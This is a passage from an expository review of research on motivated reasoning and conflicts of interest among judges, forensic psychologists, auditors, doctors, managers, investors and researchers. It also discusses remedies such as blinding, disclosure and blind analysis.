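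Part of the remaining effect may come from taking a position twice. People who learned their side early moved towards it when they heard it and again when they wrote their argument, whereas the others did both at once. Order can also matter for reasons unrelated to wishes. People remember the first and last items best, and they remember vague sentences better if they know the topic beforehand. For this reason, Little and Nunnari always put the side or endorsement first or last. The same change of order had no effect in their first experiment. They accept that no design can prove that an order effect comes from motivated reasoning.

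Self-persuasion may not be motivated reasoning at all, since a debater can want to win without necessarily wanting the motion to be right. Zhang and Rand (2025), cited by Little and Nunnari, found that paying people to attend to particular information had a similar effect to giving them a side to argue. If so, being assigned a side may bias people by directing their attention, without any wish to believe. The people in Klein and Kunda's trivia experiment had no argument to prepare, so their results are better evidence that a wish can cause bias. The lawsuit and the debates are better evidence of how taking a side affects people who have a job to do.

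Little and Nunnari suspect that politicians and activists, who argue all the time, are more prone to this bias than ordinary voters, but they did not test either group. People who argue for a living usually choose their side, so their beliefs may have led them to argue for it rather than the other way round. Assigning sides by coin toss was meant to rule this out.

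## Judges, forensic experts, auditors and doctors

Judges, forensic experts, auditors and doctors are supposed to be impartial, but some have strong political views and others earn fees from someone who would like a particular answer. Training, experience and the fear of a public mistake might protect them from bias, so results from students may not apply to them. The most informative studies randomly assign practising professionals a reason to want one answer or another, then have them all assess the same material. Researchers have done this with judges, forensic experts and auditors. For doctors, most of the evidence comes from prescribing records, which reflect real decisions but leave more room for other explanations.

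### Judges

About three-quarters of Americans think that judges rule according to their personal political views. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, tested this on 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Participants decided two invented cases under ambiguous laws. In the first, the defendants had left reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and participants decided whether this counted as depositing junk or debris. Some read that the defendants were helping immigrants, others that they were construction workers. In the second, a police officer had warned a family planning centre that a job applicant belonged to a group opposed to its views. Some read that the centre supported abortion, others that it opposed it. Participants decided whether the officer was guilty if he had not known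 that passing on the information was illegal.

The defendants' cause had no bearing on the legal question, so if people's answers varied with the cause, their sympathies were probably the reason. The public's answers did vary. Among people who valued both social hierarchy and self-reliance, 77 per cent found a violation when the containers belonged to the immigrants' helpers and 41 per cent when they belonged to the construction workers. Among people with the opposite outlook, the figures were 52 and 74 per cent. The table shows how much more likely members of each group were to find a violation when that verdict suited their outlook, averaged over the two cases.

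| Group | Effect of a welcome verdict (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

The judges' result rules out a bias as large as the public's, but not one of about five points. Kahan and colleagues calculated that the judges' answers were about 20 times as probable with no bias as with a ten-point bias, but only about three times as probable as with a five-point bias. The students' result is too imprecise to show whether they were as biased as the public or not biased at all.

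Kahan and colleagues attribute the judges' resistance to what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". Lawyers learn to recognise types of case, much as chess masters learn to recognise positions. Recognising the type directs their attention to the legally relevant features before they reason deliberately. For example, a lawyer who sees the water containers as a question about the meaning of "debris" has little reason to dwell on who left them there. This would explain why practising lawyers, who have no duty to be neutral, did about as well as judges. It also suggests that the resistance is limited to legal problems. When the same people rated the dangers of global warming and legal marijuana, judges and lawyers divided along the same lines as the public.

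The evidence that judges are protected from motivated reasoning on legal questions is stronger than the evidence that this protection doesn't extend to other questions. In the legal cases, the experimenters randomly assigned which verdict each person would welcome. In the ratings of danger, they only asked for opinions, and different prior beliefs could explain why those opinions differed. A better test would have given some judges a climate study and others the same study with its result reversed.

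The legal cases may also have been too easy for lawyers. In the police case, between 82 and 95 per cent of the lawyers whose outlooks were relevant found a violation, whichever centre the officer had warned. Wishes can have little effect when nearly everyone who knows the law thinks the answer is plain. The study would also miss any wish that all judges share, because it compares only judges with different outlooks. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie found that judges ruled differently for sympathetic and unsympathetic parties. Kahan and colleagues think this reflects a shared professional sense of what the law requires, but shared sympathy would produce the same result.

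Studies of actual rulings find a larger role for politics. In *Are Judges Political?* (2006), Cass Sunstein and others examined votes in American federal appeals courts on contested subjects such as abortion and the environment. Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side 52 per cent of the time, and Republican appointees 40 per cent.

Kahan and colleagues have two objections to studies of this kind. The first is that the cases that reach a ruling are not typical. If judges would divide on 10 of every 100 disputes, and the parties settle 80 of the other 90 because they can foresee the result, judges will divide on half of the 20 cases that remain. Settlement can therefore exaggerate the political gap, though it could not create one if judges always agreed. The second objection is that the law sometimes asks for a moral judgement, so judges may disagree without any of them misreading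 the law. In a study by Redding and Reppucci, judges' views of the death penalty affected their opinions on whether it was constitutional but not their rulings on what evidence to admit, while law students' views affected both.

Sentencing largely avoids the first objection, because every convicted defendant receives a sentence. Cohen and Yang (2019), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, studied more than 500,000 defendants in federal courts that assign cases to judges at random. The gap in sentence length between black defendants and similar non-black defendants was three months wider under Republican appointees than under Democratic appointees in the same court. The judge's politics therefore affected real punishments, but the study did not vary the judges' motives, and the judges may have differed in their beliefs about reoffending or their ideas of just punishment. These results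 are compatible with those for the water containers, since a judge can ignore a defendant's cause when interpreting a statute and still have political views about punishment.

### Forensic experts

Some American states can confine sex offenders indefinitely after their prison sentences end, if experts consider them dangerous. Each side may hire its own expert. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested whether this affects the experts' opinions in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how they did it:

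1. They gave 118 psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard scoring instruments, and 108 returned about three weeks later to score offenders' files for 400 dollars.
2. A retired lawyer met the experts for 15 minutes. He told some, chosen at random, that he worked for the prosecution, and the others that he worked for the defence. He also hinted at future work.
3. The experts scored up to four files, believing that the case was real. They all received the same files.

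Only four guessed the truth. Of the two instruments, the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R) requires experts to judge traits such as whether a person is "superficially charming", while the Static-99R relies more on recorded facts, such as past convictions.

| | PCL-R (0 to 40 points) | Static-99R (up to 12 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution experts' scores compared with defence experts' | About 3 points higher on the three main files | Higher, but by less |
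| Opposing pairs in which the prosecution's expert scored higher by more than two standard errors of measurement | 29% | 18–20% |

The largest difference in scores between psychologists who believed opposing sides had hired them was 0.85 standard deviations. For the Static-99R, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four files, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a post by a forensic psychologist.

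In 29 per cent of pairs of opposing experts, the scores differed by more than 6 points in the direction that favoured the sides that had hired them. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should have produced less than 3 per cent. That comparison overstates the effect of being hired by one side, because it assumes that experts agree as closely as they do in research. Scores on a single file ranged from about 12 to 35 among prosecution experts and from 17 to 34 among defence experts. If the standard deviation within each side was about 4 points, roughly 14 per cent of pairs would differ this much even if the two sides had the same average, and a 3-point gap between the averages would raise that to 30 per cent. Allegiance therefore seems to have roughly doubled the number of large disagreements, and ordinary inconsistency among experts accounts for the rest.

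The experiment also changed more than the experts' wishes. As a prosecutor, the lawyer said that the offenders his office brought to trial were a select group, more likely than others to reoffend. As a defender, he said that not every sex offender was dangerous. An expert with no preference could reasonably take the first remark as evidence about the person in the file. The remarks were mild, and the instruments require experts to score the record, not the lawyer's opinion, but the remarks may explain part of the gap. The hint of future work and loyalty to a team could explain the rest, and the experiment cannot separate them.

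When Murrie's team questioned the experts afterwards, according to its project report on Grantome, they all agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were relatively free of it. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older clinicians suspected younger ones. These answers make deliberate slanting less likely, although people who slant their scores on purpose may not admit it.

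The gap is about twice as large in real cases as in the experiment. Prosecution experts gave scores averaging about 24 on the PCL-R and defence experts gave the same offenders about 18, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. Real experts may be more biased towards the side that hires them, because they spend weeks with its lawyers and may interview the offender themselves. But lawyers also choose their experts. In an analysis of 558 Texas offenders, differences between evaluators accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation in scores. A prosecutor who knows which evaluators score high can hire one and get a favourable score without influencing anybody.

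Forensic experts can also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in cases that could end in a death sentence. Sixty-eight per cent would work for either side or the court, 20 per cent would refuse everyone, and 9 per cent would work for the defence, and in some cases the court, but not the prosecution. Nobody would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence. Those who favoured the defence opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would accept anyone (2.04 against 3.33 on a nine-point scale of support). Such self-selection could add to the gap between opposing experts, but only among a minority and mainly in favour of the defence.

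Experts can choose how to present a score even when the instrument leaves little room for judgement. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting the Static-99R that made the risk look as low as possible. Nobody assigned these evaluators to a side, so they may have formed their views on reporting before they began working mainly for the defence.

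It is still unclear how much these differences affect verdicts. A 6-point difference can move an offender's score across 30, the usual threshold for psychopathy. But judges and juries also hear other evidence, and earlier work by Murrie and Boccaccini suggests that jurors in these cases trust the defence's experts less than the state's.

Experts can also go wrong because they know details of a case that are irrelevant to their task, even if they don't care who wins. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) showed five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that each had judged to be a match years earlier. They told the examiners that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Four of the five changed their decision. The examiners had no client to please, but the story led them to expect a mismatch. Such details may be true and relevant to guilt, as when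 an examiner hears that a suspect has confessed. But if the confession affects the examiner's comparison and the jury also hears about the confession, the jury counts the same evidence twice.

### Auditors

Most companies choose and pay the firm that audits their accounts. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors read five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined that they had been hired by another firm that did business with it. The first group was about 30 per cent more likely to conclude that the company's accounts followed the rules. The auditors had no real client and no fee at stake, so the result suggests that identifying with a client is enough to bias an auditor's judgement. Unlike in a real audit, they also ran no risk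 of being sued for a mistake.

*Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people believe their own judgements when these favour a client. Participants valued a company on behalf of its buyer or its seller. They also gave a private valuation, which paid more the closer it came to that of impartial experts. The private valuations also leaned towards the client's interest, much like the predictions in the lawsuit game.

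Defenders of the present system reply that an audit firm's reputation is worth more than any client. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest firms, collapsed in 2002 after its failures at the energy company Enron. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) looked for bias in real audits. Auditors must warn investors if they seriously doubt that a company will survive the coming year, and clients dislike these warnings. If fees made auditors lenient, those who earned more from a struggling client should have issued fewer warnings. DeFond and colleagues found no such pattern and concluded that the threat of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees.

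Their evidence comes from real decisions, but clients paid all the auditors they compared, so it can't show what an auditor with no client would have done. Reputation and liability may also deter lying better than they prevent sincere error, since an auditor who honestly believes the accounts are sound will not feel much at risk. But auditors always know they may have to justify their judgements, and that expectation helped the people in Tetlock's simulated murder trial.

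In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who reported their emissions. In a field experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly placed some factories under a new system. A central fund paid the auditors, who were assigned to factories at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Auditors under the old system had reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit, so they were probably falsifying figures on purpose. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of motivated reasoning, though it is good evidence that payment can corrupt audits.

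### Doctors

Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 studies in *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?* In 30 of them, every analysis linked payments to more prescribing of the company's drugs, more expensive prescribing or more use of branded drugs. The other six had mixed results. Of the studies that tested for it, 25 found that larger payments went with more prescribing. DeJong and others (2016) studied nearly 280,000 American doctors and found that those who had accepted even a single meal, typically worth less than 20 dollars, prescribed more of the promoted drug.

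The association is consistent and concerns real patients, but several things could produce it:

- Sales representatives visit doctors who already prescribe the drug or seem likely to.
- The meal usually comes with information about the drug, and some of it may be correct.
- A doctor may return a favour by choosing the drug without thinking any better of it.
- A doctor may come to judge the drug more favourably because she has had something from the company.

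Only the last of these is motivated reasoning. Nine studies in the review found that prescribing changed after the payments, which makes it less likely that companies were just paying doctors who already prescribed their drugs. Larkin and others (2017) compared doctors at American teaching hospitals that restricted sales visits with similar doctors elsewhere. The share of prescriptions going to promoted drugs fell by 1.7 percentage points, from an average of about 19 per cent. The visits therefore seem to have affected prescribing, but they include both gifts and information, and the study doesn't show which mattered. Nobody has measured, on the scale of the prescribing studies, whether doctors rate the same drug trial differently when the drug's maker has just paid them.

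Diagnosis is a clearer example of error that doesn't come from a wish. In *Confirmatory information seeking is robust in psychologists' diagnostic reasoning*, Neal, MacLean and colleagues (2024) reported two experiments testing whether licensed psychologists look for evidence that supports their first diagnosis, and concluded that the habit was robust. In one of the group's experiments, 118 forensic psychologists read a case summary of about 300 words, suggested a diagnosis and chose what further information to see. Ninety-three per cent chose information that would support their diagnosis over information that would count against it.

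A psychologist who suspects depression and looks for evidence of it does not usually want the patient to be depressed. She may want to have been right, but a simpler explanation, in line with *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, is that a diagnosis tells her what to look for next. Looking for supporting evidence isn't always a mistake. If most depressed people sleep badly, the patient's answer to a question about sleep can count against the diagnosis as well as for it. Neal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to study how the habit affects accuracy. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* reports a study in which confirmation bias was said to be present in 55.6 per cent of decisions to move patients to intensive care. That figure calls for the same caution, because someone reviewing a record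 afterwards may find it hard to tell a biased search from a reasonable one.

### Telling experts to think differently

According to *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (2025), most research on forensic assessments has documented bias, and few studies have described remedies that work. Several remedies ask experts to consider the other side. This helped the business students who listed the weaknesses of their own cases, but it has helped experts less. Sauerland and others gave people acting as expert witnesses a letter from either the defence or the prosecution, and the letters biased their assessments. Neither telling them to consider evidence on both sides nor giving them three alternative scenarios removed the bias.

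Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested a more structured method that intelligence analysts use to compare explanations. Analysts list the evidence in the rows of a table and the explanations in the columns, then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. In the study, 159 psychologists and psychology students read a summary of a child sexual abuse case and judged how credible the allegation was. The researchers randomly assigned them to work for the defence, the complainant's side or the court, and to use either the table or the usual German procedure.

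Participants gave similar credibility ratings whoever had hired them, but those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the allegation more than those working for the complainant. The table did not change this. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the table, because Otzipka and Volbert planned for 206 participants but could not find enough people who knew the subject. More than half of the participants were still students, and only ten were certified specialists in legal psychology. The similar ratings mean that an expert's conclusion may not depend on who hired them, even when the reasons listed in the report are one-sided, although that list may still sway a court.

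### Keeping experts from knowing what to want

Blinding prevents an expert from learning which answer would be welcome. The strongest evidence for it comes from medicine. In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, reported by Noseworthy and others in 1994, two neurologists examined each patient, and only one of them knew which treatment the patient had received. The neurologists who knew gave scores that suggested a benefit from one of the treatments, but the scores of the others did not. Hróbjartsson and others (2012) pooled 21 trials that had used both kinds of assessor and found that those who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36 per cent on average. The assessors who knew may have hoped that the treatment worked or merely expected it to. Blinding removes both influences, so it can work even when nobody knows which one caused the bias.

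Blinding is harder in court. Palo Alto University recommends that evaluators score a file before learning who requested the assessment, where possible, but they can often tell from the lawyer's questions. Evaluators can also keep a record of their scores and check whether they give higher ones when the prosecution hires them, which would reveal a bias they cannot notice in a single case. Fingerprint laboratories can have examiners describe a print from the crime scene before they see the suspect's, so that the suspect's print cannot influence the description.

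A court can also appoint the expert itself, so that neither side is the expert's client, but this doesn't remove every source of bias. In Neal's survey, psychologists who would accept work from all three sources supported the death penalty more than those who refused all such work, so a court choosing among willing experts would draw on a skewed group. Evaluators also differ a great deal, whoever hires them. Two opposing experts at least let the court see that disagreement, which a single expert's score would hide.

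### Disclosure

The most common remedy for a conflict of interest is to make the professional disclose it. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that this can backfire. People estimated the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Some of the people advised by the second group were told about the conflict.

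| Adviser's payment | Average suggestion | Average estimate by the person advised |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | about $16 | about $14 |
| For a high estimate, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| For a high estimate, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

People discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, by about 6 dollars instead of 3. But the advisers raised their suggestions by 4 dollars, so the people they advised ended up with higher estimates than if they had not known about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that others felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning. Either way, most of the extra exaggeration was probably deliberate. The experiment therefore shows how disclosure can fail, but not how it affects an adviser who sincerely believes biased advice. Such an adviser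 may disclose a fee and feel sure that it made no difference, as Murrie's experts felt sure about their own judgement.

Disclosure may do more good if professionals can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to accept an arrangement that would reward them for biased advice. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, which let them tell the people they advised that they had no conflict.

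## Managers, investors and scientists

Judges and forensic experts rarely find out whether they were right, but a manager whose employer ranks her against her colleagues finds out every few months, and an investor can check what his shares are worth at any time. One might expect such feedback to correct people's inflated opinions of themselves.

### Managers who see their ranking every quarter

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied the managers of a chain of food and drink stores. Each quarter the firm ranks them on profit, sales growth, customer service and a review by a senior manager. Every manager receives the full ranking and discusses the results with senior managers. Managers in the top fifth typically earn a bonus of 36 per cent of their basic salary for the quarter, compared with 13 per cent for those in the bottom fifth.

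In late 2015, 239 managers predicted which fifth of the next ranking they would finish in, and could earn about 22 dollars for being right. They also recalled their place in a ranking they had seen about two months earlier, and could earn 1.50 dollars for an answer within ten places of the correct one. The firm never saw their answers.

Forty-seven per cent of managers predicted a better result than they achieved, and 17 per cent a worse one. As with Benoît and Dubra's drivers, that alone does not prove that anyone reasoned badly. But Huffman and colleagues could use the firm's records to work out what each manager should have predicted. Past results were a useful guide, since a manager in the bottom fifth one quarter had a 43 per cent chance of being there again the next quarter and a 5 per cent chance of reaching the top fifth. Judged by their previous eight quarters, 48 per cent of managers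 predicted too high a fifth and 21 per cent too low. Only 77 managers had long enough records for this comparison, but a simpler rule based on the fifth in which each manager had finished most often gave a similar imbalance of 43 to 25 per cent.

The managers may have known things that the records leave out. If they learned them before starting the job, the effect should fade as results come in, and the researchers estimate that two years is enough to correct even a very inflated starting opinion. Yet managers with at least two years' experience predicted their results correctly 35 per cent of the time, about the same as newer managers, at 36 per cent. The managers might instead have had private news about the coming quarter, such as the end of roadworks outside the store. Huffman and colleagues calculated which pattern of private news would best explain the predictions, and still found 43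 per cent of them too high and 25 per cent too low. Private news explains so little because, in a group that reasons correctly, good news for some managers has to be balanced by bad news for others, and only strong news should outweigh a long record.

The managers' memories were also skewed. Fifty-six per cent recalled a rank more than ten places better than their real one, and 24 per cent a rank more than ten places worse. The average error was more than 30 places, in a firm with about 300 stores. The best performers remembered accurately, and errors became more common further down the ranking. If managers had forgotten their rank and guessed their usual one, they should have guessed too low after a good quarter about as often as too high after a bad one.

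Managers with flattering memories were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the next ranking, with a margin of error of about 20 points. A flattering memory may lead a manager to expect too much, as in Bénabou and Tirole's theory. But the link could also arise because a manager who already thinks highly of herself and has forgotten her rank will guess a good one. The errors were least lopsided for a score that depended on a group of neighbouring stores, which suggests that self-image matters.

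Overconfident managers performed no worse than others, although they hired fewer assistant managers and gave employees less freedom in an experiment on delegation.

Heads of large companies are harder to study because they seldom take part in paid prediction experiments. Malmendier and Tate (2005) instead inferred chief executives' confidence from their personal finances. An executive whose salary and reputation already depend on one company has good reason to cash in his stock options once they are profitable, so the study classed executives who held on for years as overconfident. Investment at their companies depended more closely on available cash, as would be expected if they thought the stock market undervalued their companies and so were reluctant to raise money by selling new shares. But an executive might also keep his options because he knows of good news, wants to reassure shareholders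 or enjoys risk. The measure cannot separate these reasons from overconfidence as well as a direct question can, and even a direct measure of overconfidence would not show that a wish had caused it.

### Investors who remember their gains

Laboratory experiments make it easier to test whether biased memory causes overconfidence, because researchers can control how long people have to forget. In *Investor Memory*, Gödker, Jiao and Smeets (2025) had people choose between two investments and watch a series of gains and losses. Some recalled the results immediately and others a week later. After a week, those who had chosen the risky stock remembered 23 per cent more gains and 10 per cent fewer losses than had occurred. They were 8 percentage points more optimistic about the stock's quality than Bayes' rule implied, and 54 per cent kept investing in it when switching would have been better.

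To find out why, Gödker and colleagues ran two variations. In one, they changed the reward for accurate recall, as Zimmermann had done with the results of intelligence tests, and concluded that people were suppressing memories of their losses rather than forgetting them. In the other, some people received the stock at random instead of choosing it. They showed no memory bias, although they too would presumably have preferred gains, so the bias seems to come from the wish to have chosen well. This agrees with the weak effects of purely financial wishes on how people update their beliefs. Another possible explanation is that people expect more from a stock they picked and fill gaps in their memory accordingly.

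Real investors make similar errors. *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* reports that investors remembered the returns on their most important recent trades as higher than they were. Those with larger errors were more confident and traded more. According to The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky?*, the research covered about 900 people recruited through online forums and panels. The researchers relied on the investors to look up and report their true returns.

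People can remember the past favourably for reasons other than wishful thinking. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs*, found that investors recall their past more favourably when the market is rising. This may be because a rising market reminds them of other times when prices rose. Investors' forecasts depended more on the experiences they recalled than on those they had actually had. Gödker's comparison with randomly assigned stocks is better evidence of a motive, because resemblance to the present should affect memories of a stock whether or not the person chose it.

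Losing money does not always drive overconfident people out of the market either. Barber and others (2020), whom Gödker and colleagues cite, found that traders with a history of losses accounted for most day trading in Taiwan.

### Whether mortgage professionals saw the crash coming

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. The staff may have known the loans were bad and sold the securities anyway to earn bonuses, or they may have believed house prices would hold up. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested these explanations by looking at what middle managers in the business did with their own homes between 2004 and 2006. A manager who expected a crash could have sold a house or put off buying a bigger one.

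On average the managers neither timed the market nor acted cautiously, and some groups were particularly aggressive in increasing their exposure to housing. Their own money was at stake, so these choices are better evidence of what they believed than anything they might have said after the crash. Keeping a home is weaker evidence than buying one, because moving is costly and a family may like its home. The managers may also have known that the riskiest loans were in trouble. According to Mortgage News Daily's *Study Suggests Mortgage Market Insiders Just as Oblivious to Housing Crash*, the study suggests only that they did not expect that trouble to spread to the wider housing market.

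The result is evidence against the idea that most of them knowingly sold bad investments, but bonuses may still have contributed by giving them a motive to believe that house prices would rise. However, plenty of people with no stake in mortgage securities also expected prices to keep rising, and optimists about housing may have been more likely to take these jobs. The study shows that the belief was probably sincere, but not whether it was motivated. Whether sellers believed in the loans matters to regulators, because a threat to take back bonuses can deter someone who knows the loans are bad but has less effect on someone who thinks they are good.

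### Researchers with views on immigration

Scientists get feedback from data, but they must choose how to analyse it. In an experiment designed by Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Beforehand, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. All the teams began by reproducing an earlier study that had found no effect, then chose their own methods. They produced 1,253 estimates, some strongly negative and some strongly positive.

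Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, found that these estimates varied with the teams' politics. Of the estimates by anti-immigration teams, 11.9 per cent were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8 per cent of those by pro-immigration teams. After adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, skills and experience, Borjas and Breznau estimated the gap between the two groups at 0.085 (standard error 0.031), equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates. The gap remained when they adjusted for how strongly the teams had believed the hypothesis beforehand, which is some evidence that preferences had an effect separate from prior beliefs.

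They traced most of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine people's answers about jobs, health and other programmes into one measure
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or by the number arriving
- whether to use a statistical model that allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every country in the surveys
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

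Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates for each combination of choices and calculated that the choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. This share is probably too high. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. The average for such a combination includes only those teams' own results, so it is bound to match them.

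This can happen without anyone cheating. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers may stop searching once they find a result that makes an appealing story. Suppose that immigration has no effect, and that each reasonable model is equally likely to show a rise or a fall in support, independently of the others. A researcher who runs only one model will report a rise half the time. Another hopes for a rise and, like the people who dipped the saliva strip again after a bad result, runs a second model only if the first shows a fall. That researcher will be able to report a rise 75 per cent of the time. A colleague who hopes for a fall and works the same way will report a rise 25 per cent of the time.

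### How well the finding holds up

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but attributed the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams to the analysis. Before any adjustment, the two groups' average estimates differed by only 0.033. The gap became large only when Borjas and Breznau controlled for discipline, which in effect compares each team with others of the same academic background. A team whose background matches no other team's drops out of the comparison. Auspurg and Brüderl found that this had excluded four teams, with 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis. When they changed the coding to bring these teams back, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute,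 they found no significant effect in 81 of 84 versions of the analysis.

Breznau and Borjas (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that nothing in the comment required them to change their conclusions. They added that their critics had rechecked more than ten studies and declared every one fragile, which might itself be a sign of bias. In another version of the reply, Borjas and Breznau called the charge of a coding error "simply false". They had a reason to control for discipline, because sociologists and political scientists learn different methods and may hold different views. But *The new rule in economics* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2026) points out that the original paper used a looser threshold for significance than usual (p < 0.10 instead of 0.05), and the reply loosened it further, to 0.20.

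Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of the analysis and reported an effect at the 10 per cent level in 88 per cent of them. Their critics also ran many versions and reported one in almost none. The answer depends on which versions one considers reasonable, and Borjas and Breznau say the teams used this same freedom to choose. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, so the data could not settle the matter even if everybody agreed on the method. An effect may exist, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. It is also unclear what the teams wanted to find. A reader of the blog post noted that a libertarian might favour immigration partly because it could reduce support for welfare programmes.

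Experiments on how scientists judge other people's work avoid some of these problems. Abramowitz and others had psychologists review a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. Some versions reported that the activists had better well-being than other students, and some that they had worse, but the versions were otherwise identical. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when it reported better well-being among the activists. Finseraas and others found something similar among Norwegian researchers. Because reviewers were randomly assigned a version, other differences between the manuscripts can't explain the result. But, as with the capital punishment studies, reviewers may have been reacting to what they believed as well as to what they wanted.

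### Testing one's own therapy

Researchers who compare two kinds of psychotherapy often prefer one of them, perhaps because they invented it or trained in it. Psychologists call this preference researcher allegiance. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) cite an analysis by Luborsky and others (1999), in which allegiance explained 69 per cent of the variation in results. Later estimates are much lower. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and results, which corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variation. The link's strength also depended on whether the meta-analysts favoured the idea that allegiance causes bias.

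Researchers may simply prefer the therapy that works better. To test this, *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* examined 29 comparisons between trauma-focused treatments for post-traumatic stress. If these treatments work equally well, researchers' allegiance can't reflect a real difference between them and should not predict the results. Allegiance explained 12 per cent of the variation in the results, but the results varied little.

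A researcher who believes in a therapy may bias a trial without misjudging the data, by finding better therapists for that therapy or giving them fewer patients. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* looked for such weaknesses in 79 comparisons. If the favoured therapists are better, their patients will recover faster, and an assessor who does not know which therapy they received will correctly record the difference, but it would be a mistake to credit the therapy. Researchers could avoid this mistake by having supporters of each therapy run their own side of the trial.

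### Analysing data without seeing the answer

Blind analysis hides the result from researchers until they have settled on a method. Particle physicists have used it for decades, and the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in 2015 that other sciences should adopt it. In the immigration experiment, a computer could have added a secret number to every estimate. A researcher would then see an estimate of, say, 0.31 without knowing whether the real figure was positive or negative, so she could not stop searching when she got the result she wanted.

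But a single secret number would not be enough, because someone who hopes for a high figure could still choose whichever model gave the highest. To prevent that, the computer would have to add a different number for each model, or shuffle the data so that countries no longer matched their true levels of immigration. Either method makes it harder to notice real mistakes, such as a model that gives an absurd answer.

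Blind analysis also does not correct choices made before the analysis. A researcher who knows from experience which measure of immigration tends to give negative results can choose that measure before seeing any results. In the immigration experiment, four or five other researchers scored each method from a description that left out its results. The methods of moderate teams scored 0.35 on average, those of anti-immigration teams 0.03 and those of pro-immigration teams −0.33. This suggests that people can spot a doubtful method without knowing its results, though the reviewers may just have preferred conventional methods. Blind analysis would not have prevented bias in the psychotherapy trials if that bias came from the choice of therapists.

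### What feedback corrects

The errors in these fields are about as large as those in laboratories. The managers' predictions were too high by about nine places in a ranking of a hundred. Gödker's investors were 8 points too optimistic, Thaler's partisans trusted welcome news 9 points more than unwelcome news, and Kozakiewicz's participants overrated flattering numbers by 10 points. These figures measure different things, so their closeness may be a coincidence. The correlation of 0.262 for researcher allegiance is also close to the 0.245 that Ditto and colleagues found for partisan bias, although the first describes trials and the second individual people. Experience and high stakes may remove the bias for judges on points of law, but there is no sign that they do so in these fields.

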